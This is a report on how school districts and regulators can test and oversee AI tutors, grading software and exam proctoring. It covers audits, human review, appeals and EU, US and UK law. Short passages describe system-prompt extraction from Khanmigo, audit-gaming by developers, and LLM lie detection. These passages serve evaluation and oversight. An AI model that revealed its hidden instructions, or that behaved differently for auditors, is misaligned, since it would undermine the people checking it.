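Any of these results can become outdated when the software changes. Syed (2026), in *TEAS*, warns that model updates can change explanations and grading criteria without notice. Syed runs an education technology company and is promoting a standard, but the risk doesn't depend on that standard. The two tutors in *The Missing Evaluation Axis* both used GPT-4 and differed only in their instructions, so the district's sample clause, which requires notice of a new model or threshold, should add "or the instructions given to the model".

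After each notice of an update, staff can send 200 stored questions to both the old version and the new one. Suppose the new version fails 12 questions that the old one handled well, and handles well two that the old one failed. An exact form of McNemar's test, which suits small numbers, gives a p-value of about 0.01. Staff should read the 12 failures before pupils get the update. This requires the provider to keep both versions running during the notice period. The district should also keep some questions secret and replace them periodically, or the provider may tune the chatbot to the test.

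### Whether pupils learn to work without the tutor

A chatbot can pass all the tests described so far and still leave pupils worse at maths. Benner and colleagues summarise a growing number of causal studies in which students did better in maths, programming and writing while they had AI, but results were mixed once they had to work without it. Tools that give hints and ask questions looked more promising than general chatbots.

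*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. They practised maths with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, with a version that had teachers' instructions to give hints, or with only their books and notes. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the hint-giving version by 127%. In the exam that followed, which students took without AI, those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had used only books and notes. Students who had used the hint-giving version scored about the same as the books-and-notes group, so the safeguards largely prevented the harm but produced no gain. Today's models make fewer mistakes than GPT-4 did, but pupils can copy their answers just as easily.

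Other trials are more encouraging. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin and colleagues, 2025) compared a carefully designed AI tutor with a well-taught class among 194 physics students at Harvard. Students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time. But they were tested immediately after each lesson, and results from Harvard undergraduates may not apply to 11-year-olds who just want to finish their homework.

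The district can run its own trial before it buys. If it randomly assigns 600 pupils, half to the tutor with the chat and half to the tutor without it, a paper test two weeks later has about an 80% chance of detecting a 9-point difference in pass rates. Assigning whole classes would be easier to organise but would need more pupils. Scores on homework done with the chat can't replace the paper test, because in the Turkish trial the clearest rises in those scores came without a rise in learning.

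### Documents without working controls

Many of vendors' promises concern practices that users cannot see, and vendors usually support these promises with a policy document. Between September and December 2025, the EDDS Institute audited ten platforms widely used in UK schools to see whether such documents matched practice. It described the results in written evidence to the UK Parliament's Education Committee in May 2026.

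The auditors reviewed documents, inspected the technology, walked through the products and examined the companies behind them. They covered eight areas, including data governance, cybersecurity, AI and safeguarding, and rated each control as demonstrated, partial or not evidenced. A strong result in one area could not make up for a failure in another. If a company restricted access, the auditors counted that as a risk.

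Companies typically had compliance policies but not controls that the auditors could verify. Several companies that handled children's data could not show a completed data protection impact assessment, clear responsibility for data, security testing or safeguarding controls. Rules for AI features were often underdeveloped or missing.

The institute names no vendors and gives hardly any counts. "Multiple cases" could mean three or eight of the ten, and the institute doesn't say how many platforms passed. It calls the consolidated audit report "forthcoming" and offers the underlying evidence to the committee on request. The institute also provides independent audits, as its founder, Hillman, states in a paper for the London School of Economics, so it has an interest in concluding that schools need them.

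One of its two published examples, "Vendor A", is a maths and spelling platform for children aged about 5 to 14, much like the district's tutor. The scorecard rates it "strong" on privacy and cybersecurity but also lists an incomplete impact assessment and limited documented penetration testing (attempts by hired experts to break in). A school that read only the ratings would miss both problems. The institute may give other evidence more weight, but it doesn't explain its weighting in the published scorecard.

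The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, does not sell audits, and it found similar gaps when it audited 28 providers in 2024 and 2025. It published the findings in *Edtech examined* in June 2026. According to Schools Week's *Ed tech companies used pupil data without telling schools*, 70% of the providers could not show that the school or child had agreed to additional uses of the data, such as product development. The article also gives a 70% figure for failing to document data breaches or following incorrect procedures to handle them. The law firm Freeths adds that 70% of the agreements with schools lacked detail or did not fully comply with the UK GDPR.

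The ICO made 596 recommendations, about 21 per company, and the companies accepted 98% of them. The suppliers' trade association pointed out that the ICO had also found substantial good practice. Taking part was voluntary, as Mills & Reeve's *Edtech* (2026) notes, so the companies that stayed away may be worse. The ICO doesn't name the companies, and in *IC-393131-T1Y4* (2025), its reply to an information request, it withheld the names of those it had audited in 2024. Jen Persson of the campaign group Defend Digital Me told Schools Week that schools therefore can't tell which products were breaking the law.

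A district can test some controls itself, without waiting for either body to publish names.

| Vendor's claim | Usual document | A check that could prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "We delete chats after 30 days" | Retention policy | Type an invented phrase into the chat, then have the provider search for it on day 31 while the auditor watches, including at the firm that supplies the model |
| "A person reviews every safety alert" | Safeguarding policy | Trigger an alert outside school hours and time the response |
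| "Teachers see only their own pupils" | Access policy | Log in as a test teacher and try to open another school's class |
| "Experts have tested our security" | Certificate | Ask for the date and scope of the test and proof of the repairs |

### What each level of access allows

How much an auditor can verify depends on what the vendor opens up, and each step costs the vendor something.

| Access | What an auditor can establish | What stays hidden | Cost to the vendor |
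|---|---|---|---|
| Public information and any free version | What the company promises; how the free version behaves | Whether schools get the same version | Very little, apart from bad publicity |
| Test account | Bias in paired tests, safety responses, accuracy, effects of updates | What real pupils experience; what happens to stored data | Computing and staff time; some risk that testers copy the product or learn how to defeat its safeguards |
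| Logs and internal data | Results for real pupils, handling of alerts, deletion | Why the model produces a given reply | Work to protect pupils' privacy; exposure of trade secrets and of past failures |
| Inside of the model | Some forms of manipulation | How well pupils learn | The greatest risk to trade secrets; a provider that rents its model may be unable to grant it |

An outsider without an account can sometimes build a copy of a chatbot by extracting its hidden instructions and giving them to the same underlying model. In October 2024, Harvey and colleagues got realistic-looking instructions out of Khanmigo just by asking for them. But a copy lacks the real product's other parts, such as the calculator Khanmigo uses for arithmetic, so it can't show how often the real product makes arithmetic mistakes.

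In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much access to a model's internals helps an auditor. They trained detectors for three audit tasks and varied the depth of access, the number of queries and the detector's size. When the task was to estimate a fairness gap in small prediction models, more queries generally reduced the error by 4 to 10 percentage points, provided the detector was large enough, while deeper access reduced it by only 1 to 3 points. For a paired test of the chat, a district should therefore probably negotiate for a high message limit before it negotiates for access to the model's internals.

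When a developer instead cheated by reporting the model's answer to another question, an auditor who saw only final answers did no better than chance, however many queries the auditor made. With full access to the model's internal layers, the average AUC rose to roughly 0.7, which is still far from reliable. In a third task, detecting lies by large language models, detectors with 100 transcripts and a view of one internal layer scored slightly higher (0.92) than detectors with 3,000 transcripts and no such view (0.90). On kinds of lies that the detectors had not seen in training, the average fell to 0.67 even with full access.

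Goyal and colleagues used small artificial models for the first two tasks and didn't study tutoring products, logs or documents, so their figures can't set a standard for schools. Manipulation is still a risk in schools, because a provider that knows which accounts belong to the auditor could give those accounts a better model or a stricter safety filter. To check for this, the district can send part of its test from ordinary-looking pupil accounts on unannounced dates and compare the replies with those the auditor's accounts receive.

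## Human review, explanations and appeals

Software will produce some wrong scores and false accusations against pupils, however carefully a school tests it. Laws and school policies usually rely on a person to catch these errors. In the maths district, a teacher approves each unit score before it counts towards the term grade. This protects pupils only if the teacher can find a mistake and is free to correct it.

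### What a reviewer needs

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats oversight as more a problem of organisation than of screen design. Reviewers should know that they may overrule the software, and they should train on cases with known errors. Where employers measure how fast reviewers work, overruling the software should not harm their careers. The pressure in a school may be milder, but if teachers have to justify every changed score in writing and can approve unchanged scores with one click, most will probably approve the software's scores.

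A teacher with 120 pupils who sets aside an hour to check unit scores has 30 seconds for each. Reading the answers behind a score might take three minutes, or six hours for all 120. The district could instead ask teachers to check fewer scores, but more thoroughly. Each teacher would write down the mark they expect for each pupil, based on classwork, before seeing the tutor's scores. They would then read the answers of every pupil whose score differs from the expected mark by more than 10 points, and of ten others chosen at random. The random checks are included because a teacher who underestimates a pupil may agree with software that makes the same mistake.

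The teacher also needs to see the exercises and answers. Nobody could tell from the score alone that the tutor had marked 0,5 wrong because it accepts only a decimal point.

The district should also record how often teachers change a score. *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can’t replace them*, from the University of Michigan, describes software that suggested feedback on student essays. Teaching assistants at the university agreed with 88% of its judgements and corrected the other 12%. In a randomised trial with 354 students, this feedback led to better revisions than feedback from humans alone. The 12% correction rate shows that the assistants didn't approve everything, but not whether they caught the right errors. A rate near zero would be just as hard to interpret, because the software might be very accurate or the reviewers might not be checking its work.

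Planting errors would show whether teachers catch wrong scores when they review them. Suppose staff mix 30 deliberately wrong scores in with the real ones, then remove the planted scores before any pupil sees a result. If teachers correct 27, they catch about 90% of such errors, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 74% to 97%. If they correct only nine, their approval offers pupils little protection against wrong scores.

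### Evidence that reviewers defer

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos ran a randomised experiment with more than 1,300 teachers in Greece. According to Monash University's *AI blind spot*, all the teachers saw the same student work with a deliberately incorrect grade. One group heard that a fellow teacher had given the grade, and the other that an AI system had. When the grade was too harsh, the "grading fairness gap" was 22% larger among teachers told that AI had given it, according to The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers*. The gap is presumably the distance between the fair grade and the one the teacher settled on, so a 22% increase could still be a small part of a grade. The teachers also didn't know the student, and the effect might be weaker for one they teach every day.

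Explanations can make people rely even more on wrong AI suggestions. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, people who saw wrong AI suggestions made wrong decisions more often than a control group that saw no suggestions. Adding written reasoning increased this over-reliance, while highlighting the relevant passages had no notable effect. A vendor that attaches fluent written reasons to every score may therefore make teachers less likely to catch errors. Highlighting the answers that lowered the score is probably safer.

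Human reviewers don't always defer to software. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2018 study by Stevenson in which judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations, then gradually returned to their earlier habits. If the software is more accurate than its reviewers, ignoring it harms people too, so a school shouldn't aim for a high rate of overrides.

*DOCUEVAL* (2025) presents a document evaluation tool that makes reviewers finish their own assessment before they see the AI's, then shows the two side by side. Reviewers therefore aren't tempted to copy the AI, but the process takes about as long as marking without it, so a school could use it only for samples and appeals.

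### The arithmetic of flags

Even fairly accurate exam monitoring software can flag more honest candidates than cheats, because far more candidates are honest. For example, if 2% of 10,000 candidates cheat, a detector that catches 80% of the cheats and wrongly flags 2% of the honest candidates will flag 160 cheats and 196 honest candidates.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheated | 160 | 40 | 200 |
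| Honest | 196 | 9,604 | 9,800 |
| Total | 356 | 9,644 | 10,000 |

Of the 356 flagged candidates, 196 (55%) are innocent. The vendor could still truthfully advertise nearly 98% accuracy, because the software classifies 9,764 of the 10,000 candidates correctly.

The result depends heavily on the share of candidates who cheat (the base rate), which a school rarely knows. If 10% cheat, 18% of those flagged are innocent, but if only 0.5% cheat, the innocent share rises to 83%. If 2% cheat, getting that share down to 5% would require the vendor to cut wrong flags from 2% of honest candidates to less than 0.09%, without missing any more cheats.

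A second flag in another exam is weaker evidence of cheating than it seems. If the errors were independent, only about four of the 9,800 honest candidates would trigger the software twice, but a candidate who has a tic or a poor webcam may trigger it every time.

Many schools and universities decide misconduct cases on the balance of probabilities, which means that cheating must be more likely than not. A flag alone gives a 45% chance of cheating and fails even that test. On a flag alone, a school must not:

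- stop the exam or lock the candidate out
- withhold or cancel the result
- record misconduct, or report it to a university or employer
- require the candidate to prove their innocence
- count the software's "suspicion score" as further evidence, since it comes from the same recording

Staff can watch the recording, compare it with the candidate's answers and ask the candidate what happened. If they clear 90% of the innocent candidates and confirm 90% of the cheats, about 20 of the 164 people they accuse (12%) will be innocent. If they mostly defer to the software, clearing only 30% of the innocent and confirming 95% of the cheats, 47% of the accused will be innocent. Even the careful reviewers are wrong too often to justify a severe penalty without evidence from outside the recording. Reviewing every flag for 15 minutes takes 89 hours, which a college should budget for before it buys the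 software.

### The Dutch complaint about face detection

Monitoring software can also disadvantage honest candidates without accusing them of anything. Robin Pocornie, a student at Vrije Universiteit (VU) Amsterdam, took online exams in 2020–21 using Proctorio software that checked through the webcam whether someone was present. She repeatedly got messages such as "face not found" and had to sit with a lamp shining in her face, according to Times Higher Education's *University’s use of online proctor in exams ‘not discriminatory’* (2023). She suspected that the software had trouble detecting her dark skin and complained to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights.

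In an interim ruling published on 9 December 2022, the institute found enough evidence to presume discrimination. Pocornie could not inspect the software, so the institute accepted general research showing that face detection performs worse on darker skin. It also relied on the login problems that both sides agreed she had experienced. The university then had ten weeks to prove that the software had not discriminated. PONT Data&Privacy's *First time presumption of algorithmic discrimination successfully substantiated* (2022) reports that the university had until then pointed to an unpublished vendor study and to login data that didn't properly compare her with other students.

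The final ruling, on 17 October 2023, cleared the university over its use of the software. The institute accepted that Pocornie had not had more problems than other students and that causes such as a poor internet connection and her glasses explained the problems she did have. Proctorio states in its *Response to RTL Nieuws* that she got into 14 of her 15 exams within a minute and was delayed by two minutes in the other. But the institute found that the university had discriminated in handling her complaint, which it left for seven months, according to Ad Valvas' *‘VU didn’t discriminate with software, but they did with handling the complaint’*. The institute did not blame the university for trusting the vendor's information under the pressure of the pandemic, an excuse that a school buying such software today couldn't use.

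The institute left open whether the software discriminates in other situations, and one student's logins could hardly have settled that. If the check failed 5% of the time for students with dark skin and 1% of the time for others, a student with dark skin would still have a 46% chance of getting through 15 exams without a failure. Detecting the difference would take records from many students, and since universities don't normally record skin colour, they would probably have to test the software with volunteers.

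The institute's rulings are not binding, and it cannot impose fines or award damages (Erasmus Magazine, *Anti-cheating software could be racist, says human rights institute*, 2022). Still, a government letter published by the Dutch senate, the Eerste Kamer (2025), reports that more than three-quarters of the institute's findings of discrimination lead to measures.

### England's 2020 exam grades

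England cancelled its school exams in 2020 because of the pandemic, and the exam regulator, Ofqual, used a statistical model to award grades, including those for A-levels, which decide most university places. Teachers submitted a grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject. For larger classes, the model ignored the teachers' grades and used the ranking. It estimated how many of each grade a school should get, mainly from the school's recent results and the pupils' earlier attainment, and then assigned the grades in rank order. An excellent pupil at a school with weak past results could therefore miss the top grade.

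When pupils got their A-level results on 13 August, about 39% of the grades were lower than those their teachers had submitted. Very small classes kept the teachers' grades, which tended to help private schools. Ofqual published a long technical explanation of the model that day, but it gave individual pupils almost nothing they could use to challenge their grades. Each grade depended largely on other people's results, and there was no exam paper to re-mark.

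Only schools could appeal, and only on narrow grounds such as an error in the data. The government promised that pupils could also rely on their mock exam results. Ofqual published rules for this on 15 August and withdrew them the same day, when universities were already filling places. On 17 August the government abandoned the model, and each pupil received the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated grade.

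The government had wanted to prevent grade inflation, and its concern was justified. After the teachers' grades were restored, the share of A-level entries graded A or A* rose to about 38%, from about 25% in 2019. The model had kept the national totals steady, but no one could tell from those totals whether a particular pupil deserved a B.

### An appeal procedure for the unit score

*Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) defines accountability as someone's ability to demand information, discuss it, reach a judgement and impose a sanction, which should lead to changes in the AI. The district can design its appeal procedure similarly and set deadlines to prevent a wait like the one in Amsterdam.

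| Step | What the district does | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Tells the pupil and parents that software calculated the score, what it counts towards and how to appeal | With every score |
| Reasons | Shows the answers behind the score and explains them in words an 11-year-old can follow | 3 school days after a request |
| Suspension | Leaves the score out of the term grade and out of decisions about maths sets | From the day of the appeal |
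| New reviewer | Has a maths teacher who did not approve the score mark the answers before seeing it | 10 school days after the appeal |
| Correction | Changes the score, the stored answers and the mastery estimate | 5 school days after the decision |
| Others affected | Has the provider search all pupils' logs for the same error, and corrects every case | 20 school days after the decision |

Suppose the unit score is the percentage of right answers in the last 20 exercises, and a pupil who writes decimal commas gets 60. The explanation could be "The tutor marked eight answers wrong. Four of them were decimals that you wrote with a comma." The pupil can then see what to dispute. Teachers also need to understand the score, because students may ask them about it. In *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025), a teacher recalled students asking whether an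 AI grade was accurate and "what it really meant".

Correcting the score to 80 is not enough. If the tutor still records 0,5 as a wrong third answer after two right ones, it will estimate the pupil's mastery of that skill at about 72% instead of 98.9% and would keep giving them exercises they don't need.

Running the tutor again does not count as a review, because a second run might produce a better score without anyone finding out what went wrong. In *Automated Grading with AI?*, Mühlhoff and Quägwer (2026) tested two widely used grading tools and found that identical work got considerably different grades.

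The district also decides that an appeal cannot lower a score, since pupils who are unsure would otherwise not appeal. Some will appeal just to delay a bad result, but they gain little if the review takes ten days. If each pupil gets six scores a year and families appeal against 1% of them, the district will have 480 appeals a year, which would take 240 hours at half an hour each.

Checking whether an error affected other learners matters because software can repeat the same mistake across a whole year group. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) compared seven AI graders with teaching assistants on up to 56 student projects. All seven gave lower marks on average, by 6 to 48 points out of 100, though they used a slightly different marking scheme and had no report on how the students' code ran. The grader whose marks correlated best with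 the assistants' still marked 41 points lower on average. A successful appeal against a mark from such a grader would be a reason to re-mark every project.

Appeals rarely reveal errors in a pupil's favour. The AI grader in *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) gave handwritten university exams an average of 0.68 marks more than the human grader, and few students would appeal against a higher mark. Families who are confident in dealing with schools are also probably more likely to appeal. The district therefore has teachers re-mark a random sample of scores each term, whether or not anyone has objected.

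If the cause is a setting, a named official should approve any change to it, because the change affects every pupil. Varadaraju and Vijayakumar give the example of a university that alerts advisers to students with a risk score of 60 or more. Lowering the cutoff to 40 could drastically increase the number of students flagged, and they argue that nobody should make such a change informally.

### The right to an explanation in Article 86

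The district's procedure goes further than the AI Act requires. Under the text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person can demand an explanation when three conditions hold:

- A deployer has made a decision on the basis of output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III (critical infrastructure is excepted).
- The decision has legal effects or affects the person similarly significantly.
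- The person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. If the district puts a pupil in a lower maths set for a year because of unit scores, the pupil would have a good claim to an explanation, since EU law recognises education as a fundamental right. A single score that slightly lowers one term grade may not have a significant enough effect to require one.

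Article 86 gives the pupil no right to a new decision, a human reviewer or corrected data. The duty to explain falls on the district, so a pupil can't use the article to demand an explanation from the provider. The article also doesn't cover systems outside the high-risk list, and the European Commission reads that list as excluding plagiarism checks on homework.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 also applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, takes this to mean that the GDPR's right to an explanation of automated decisions comes first. Article 86 would then matter most when a person makes the decision with the software's help, such as when a teacher approves a unit score.

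It is unclear whether anyone can use the Article 86 right yet. The part of the Act that contains it has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. But the amending law reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) delays the rules that classify education systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027. A court could decide that no system is legally high-risk until then, and that the right therefore applies to none.

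### Decisions to leave with learners and teachers

An appeal can correct a bad decision only after the software has made it, so the district should also ask which decisions to give the software at all. The Agency Allocation Framework, which Borchers and colleagues published in April 2026, breaks this question into five steps:

1. Specify the decision.
2. Identify who can make, veto or override it.
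3. Describe how the system presents the options.
4. State what counts as evidence and who answers for errors.
5. Set the period over which to judge the results.

Borchers and colleagues apply these steps to a pupil who gets stuck on a problem. If the tutor gives a hint automatically after several errors, the tutor largely determines when the pupil gets help. Requiring the pupil to ask leaves that choice to the pupil, though a prominent button still encourages asking. Automatic hints may look better over one lesson because pupils finish more problems, but over a year pupils may get too little practice at judging when they need help. The tutor's logs can't show which is happening, because frequent hint use could mean good support, too much guidance, or pupils clicking through to the answer.

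The framework is conceptual and leaves open who should make each decision. But Borchers and colleagues favour "bounded agency", which means offering learners a few choices that are understandable, meaningful and preferably reversible. They point out that learners often don't want many choices. A reasonable division of decisions for the maths tutor might be as follows.

| Decision | Who makes it | Reason |
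|---|---|---|
| Next exercise within a topic | Software, unless the pupil asks for more practice | A poor choice wastes a few minutes |
| When to take a hint | Pupil, with a reminder after several errors | Knowing when to ask for help is part of learning |
| When to leave a topic | Software proposes; pupil or teacher can refuse | Later topics build on this one |
| Unit score in the term grade | Teacher | It goes on the pupil's school report |
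| Maths set for next year | Teachers, after hearing the pupil and parents | It lasts a year and depends on things the tutor can't record |
| Finding that a pupil cheated | Staff who have heard the pupil | More than half of the flags may be wrong |

The teacher's authority over the unit score does little good without time to check the score. If the district can't provide that time, it should switch the score off and grade the unit with a paper test. The tutor can still choose exercises.

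## Rules for online course platforms

An adult who buys the maths tutor as an online course has no teacher to check the score and no school district to test the product beforehand. The company is both provider and deployer. The only contract is the company's terms of service, which the learner accepts with one click and cannot negotiate.

The terms of large platforms leave much of the risk with learners. Coursera, which sells courses from universities and companies, announced that its AI tutor, Coach, would offer learning assistance, interactive instruction and career guidance (Coursera, 2024). Its 2026 terms of use make learners responsible for verifying any AI output they use in their coursework, according to ConductAtlas, an archive of companies' terms. Someone learning fractions can hardly verify an explanation of fractions, because that requires the knowledge the course is meant to teach.

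ConductAtlas' *Coursera Terms of Use* reports that Coursera limits its liability to $20 or the fees a user paid in the past six months. Disputes must go to individual arbitration, a private procedure that replaces the courts. ConductAtlas' *Mandatory Binding Arbitration and Class Action Waiver* explains that Udemy, a marketplace where independent instructors sell courses, has a similar clause that also rules out class actions. Users with a complaint about a $30 course are unlikely to go through arbitration alone.

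In August 2021, a customer sued Udemy over allegedly misleading discounts and sought to represent other buyers. Less than three months later, Udemy asked the court to send the dispute to arbitration, according to the *Williams v Udemy settlement agreement*. The two sides then settled. The case did not involve AI.

European learners have more protection, because unfair terms in consumer contracts don't bind them. In the UK, a compulsory arbitration clause is automatically unfair for claims of up to £5,000. Regulators can act whatever the terms say, because they aren't parties to the contract.

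### Who requires the course, and what it leads to

A platform's duties depend largely on who requires the course and what it leads to, because a student has to use courseware that their college assigns, and a bad mark may stay on record. Someone who downloads a language app for a holiday can delete it. US federal law and UK law have no general high-risk class for AI, so most duties there come from privacy, consumer and disability law.

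| Type of course | EU | US | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open course that an adult chooses | Usually not high-risk; GDPR, consumer law and the duty to disclose a chatbot apply | Truthful advertising, fair billing, disability law | UK GDPR, consumer law, Equality Act |
| Language app | As above, but high-risk if it infers emotions from the voice | As above, plus COPPA if it targets under-13s or knows they use it | As above, plus the children's code if under-18s are likely to use it |
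| Accredited online degree | High-risk for admissions, marks that count and exam monitoring | FERPA and federal aid conditions, if the college takes federal money | Conditions for registered universities and colleges |
| Courseware that a college assigns | High-risk if its marks count; the college is the deployer | FERPA through the college; in California, the student privacy law from July 2027 | UK GDPR, usually with the college as controller; Equality Act |
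| Course sold to children at home | Usually not high-risk; a parent must agree if the company relies on a young child's consent | COPPA: verifiable parental consent under 13 | Children's code |

One company can appear in several rows. For example, Coursera offers both open courses and degrees, so it has to classify each use of its software separately. When a child learns at home, the company also can't rely on a school's authorisation and has to get consent from each family.

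It is unclear whether the EU AI Act's ban on emotion recognition in education covers language apps that detect frustration in a learner's voice. The law firm CMS's summary, *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices Part II*, lists emotion detection in an online language course among the uses outside the ban. But Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* reports that the Dutch data protection authority interprets the ban as covering online and distance learning. If the ban doesn't apply, such an app is still high-risk as a biometric system, whether or not the learner chose to use it.

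### The own-choice and credential rule

Under paragraph 225 of the European Commission's draft guidelines, an AI tool that students choose to use for learning outside the formal system is not high-risk if the institution where they are enrolled doesn't require it. This exception does not apply if the tool leads to a credential, certificate or other validation that the relevant public authorities recognise, because the result can then affect the person's education or career.

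For the adult version of the maths tutor, the classification would depend on the certificate:

- **The company issues its own certificate of completion.** The tutor is not high-risk.
- **A national qualifications authority recognises the certificate, and the tutor's score decides who gets it.** The tutor is high-risk, and from December 2027 the company would have the duties of both provider and deployer.
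- **An independent exam board sets and marks the test for a recognised certificate.** The tutor only prepares people for it, so it is probably not high-risk.
- **A college assigns the course and counts the score.** The learner no longer uses the tutor by choice, so paragraph 225 doesn't help the company.

The rule makes sense for a holiday language app, but public recognition is a poor measure of what a certificate is worth. An employer may care more about a well-known company's certificate than about one from a national register. Duolingo's English test is also hard to classify. Its scoring uses AI and many universities accept it for admission, but a university that accepts a test may not count as a "relevant public authority" that recognises it. The test might still be high-risk if it is meant to help decide admission.

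The draft is also unclear about courses that employers require. If a company tells its staff to take the maths course, they haven't chosen it freely, but no educational institution requires it either. The employer's use of the scores could still be high-risk under the AI Act's employment heading, for instance if the scores affect promotion.

Public recognition would bring the high-risk duties, so a provider may have a reason to avoid it. A court might also reject the rule, because the AI Act's list of education uses has no exception for learners' own choice, and the Commission's own draft counts adult-education bodies that issue certificates as educational institutions.

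### Consumer protection

Consumer law applies to every platform that sells to the public, whether or not its AI is high-risk. It can force a company to correct its advertising, cancel subscriptions and give refunds. US law requires companies with recurring charges to disclose the terms clearly, get informed consent and offer a simple way to stop the charges. In September 2025 Chegg, a US company that sells homework help and study tools, agreed to pay $7.5 million for refunds to settle with the Federal Trade Commission. According to Hunton's *FTC Settles Allegations of Unlawful Cancellation Practices by Ed Tech Provider*, the agency alleged that parents and students had to click through many confusing pages to cancel, and that Chegg failed to honour some requests. The allegations concerned billing and didn't involve AI.

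An older case is closer to the question of whether a product teaches anything. In 2016 Lumos Labs, which sold brain-training games under the name Lumosity, paid $2 million to settle the Commission's charges that it lacked evidence for its claims, including that the games would improve performance at school and work. That case did not involve AI either, but the same requirement for evidence applies to an advert that promises faster learning with an AI tutor. It does not prevent a company from selling a bad tutor if the company promises very little.

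EU and UK law also give the buyer a claim if a digital product doesn't match its description or isn't fit for its usual purpose. The seller must then repair it, reduce the price or, in serious cases, give a refund. An adult whose tutor repeatedly teaches a wrong rule for adding fractions probably has a claim, but it may be worth little more than the price of the course.

### Accessibility law

Accessibility law can force a platform to change its product. In 2015 the course platform edX settled with the US Department of Justice, which had alleged that edX's website and apps were not fully accessible to disabled people. edX did not admit a violation, but it agreed to follow a technical standard that covers features such as captions and compatibility with screen readers. An AI tutoring chat that a blind learner can't operate raises the same problem, though the edX case did not involve AI. US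 courts disagree about whether disability law covers businesses that exist only online.

The European Accessibility Act has applied to online sales to consumers since June 2025, except for service companies with fewer than ten staff and low turnover. It clearly covers the pages where people choose and pay for a course, but it is less clear whether it covers the lessons. In the UK, the Equality Act requires reasonable adjustments for disabled users.

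A platform can respond to accessibility rules by withdrawing material. After the Department of Justice found in 2016 that many of the University of California, Berkeley's free online recordings were inaccessible to people with disabilities, the university removed more than 20,000 video and audio files from public view. Accessibility standards also don't test whether the teaching is correct, so a course can meet them and still contain wrong explanations.

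### Accreditation and student funding

Accreditors and public funders can set conditions for teaching, but only for institutions that want their approval or money. A US college needs accreditation before its students can get federal aid, and its online courses must include regular and substantive interaction with instructors. Interaction with a chatbot probably doesn't count, because instructors must meet the accreditor's qualification standards. In England, universities and colleges must register with the Office for Students before their students can get public loans, and the regulator can fine or deregister them.

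The potential sanction is so large that it can be hard to use. In 2017 the US Education Department's inspector general recommended that Western Governors University, an online university, return $713 million in federal aid because many of its courses offered too little interaction with instructors. The Department decided in 2019 not to demand the money, partly because its rules had been unclear. The dispute concerned how the university divided teaching among different staff, not AI.

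Funders can also make funding depend on results. Since July 2026, low-income US students have been able to use federal grants for some job-training programmes of 8 to 15 weeks, provided that at least 70% of a programme's students finish and at least 70% find jobs. These conditions apply whatever software a programme uses. But they give programmes a reason to admit people who are likely to finish anyway, and a course recommender could steer others elsewhere without anyone noticing.

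None of this reaches the company behind the adult maths course if it offers no accredited degree and takes no public money.

### What platforms must disclose about recommendations

Article 27 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online intermediaries, requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language. They must give the reasons for each parameter's relative importance and describe any options users have to change the recommendations. Even useful information may not help people if it is hidden in the terms of service, as the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) points out.

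The duties depend on size:

- **Fewer than 50 staff and a turnover of no more than €10 million:** the platform is generally exempt from Article 27.
- **Larger platforms:** they must make the disclosures.
- **At least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the Commission designates the platform:** it must also offer recommendations without profiling, assess systemic risks, pay for a yearly independent audit and give approved researchers access to data.

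Few course platforms are likely to reach the highest tier's threshold of 45 million monthly European users soon. Brainly's *Monthly Active European Users* gives an average of 5,523,827 for the homework-help service in a period starting in January 2025, about 12% of the threshold. Even Anthropic reported that its services had well below 45 million users in the six months to October 2025.

The DSA defines an online platform as a service that stores and publishes material for its users. Udemy fits because outside instructors upload courses, but a company that sells only its own maths course doesn't. Article 27 wouldn't require that company to disclose that it recommends its most expensive module to everyone. EU consumer law requires marketplaces of any size to explain how they rank search results and to label paid placements, but these rules don't cover recommendations that appear without a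 search.

A list of ranking factors may reveal little without their weights. In the Udemy forum thread *At what point does Udemy prioritize and promote our courses*, staff member Almeida told an instructor that search rankings depend on relevance, the number of reviews and their quality, among other things. The answer gave no weights, so nobody can tell from it whether 10,000 mediocre reviews beat 50 excellent ones. It was meant as advice, so it doesn't show whether Udemy complies with Article 27. Instructors can't stop Udemy from applying AI models to their courses for search and recommendations, even by opting out of its generative AI programme.

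The yearly transparency reports required by the DSA are mostly about removing content. For instance, Skillshare's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report 2025* describes automated fraud detection and human review of appeals. Udemy's *How to Report Abuse* gives EU users six months to appeal a moderation decision, but learners can't use that process to challenge poor recommendations, because those aren't moderation decisions.

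A platform that wanted outsiders to be able to check its recommendations could publish:

1. each factor and its approximate weight, including the platform's profit on a course, with the date of every change
2. a downloadable catalogue with each course's subject, level, price, rating, enrolment and last update
3. the quality of recommendations and the share of learners who finish them, by learner group and with the number of learners
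4. a set of invented learner profiles, with the courses the system recommended to each

The profiles would be especially useful, because an outsider could recreate them and see whether the live system gives similar results.

### Testing a recommender without the platform's help

Researchers can run their own recommenders on public data, as Marras and colleagues did to measure equality of learning opportunity. This shows how types of algorithms behave, but not what a platform's live system recommends.

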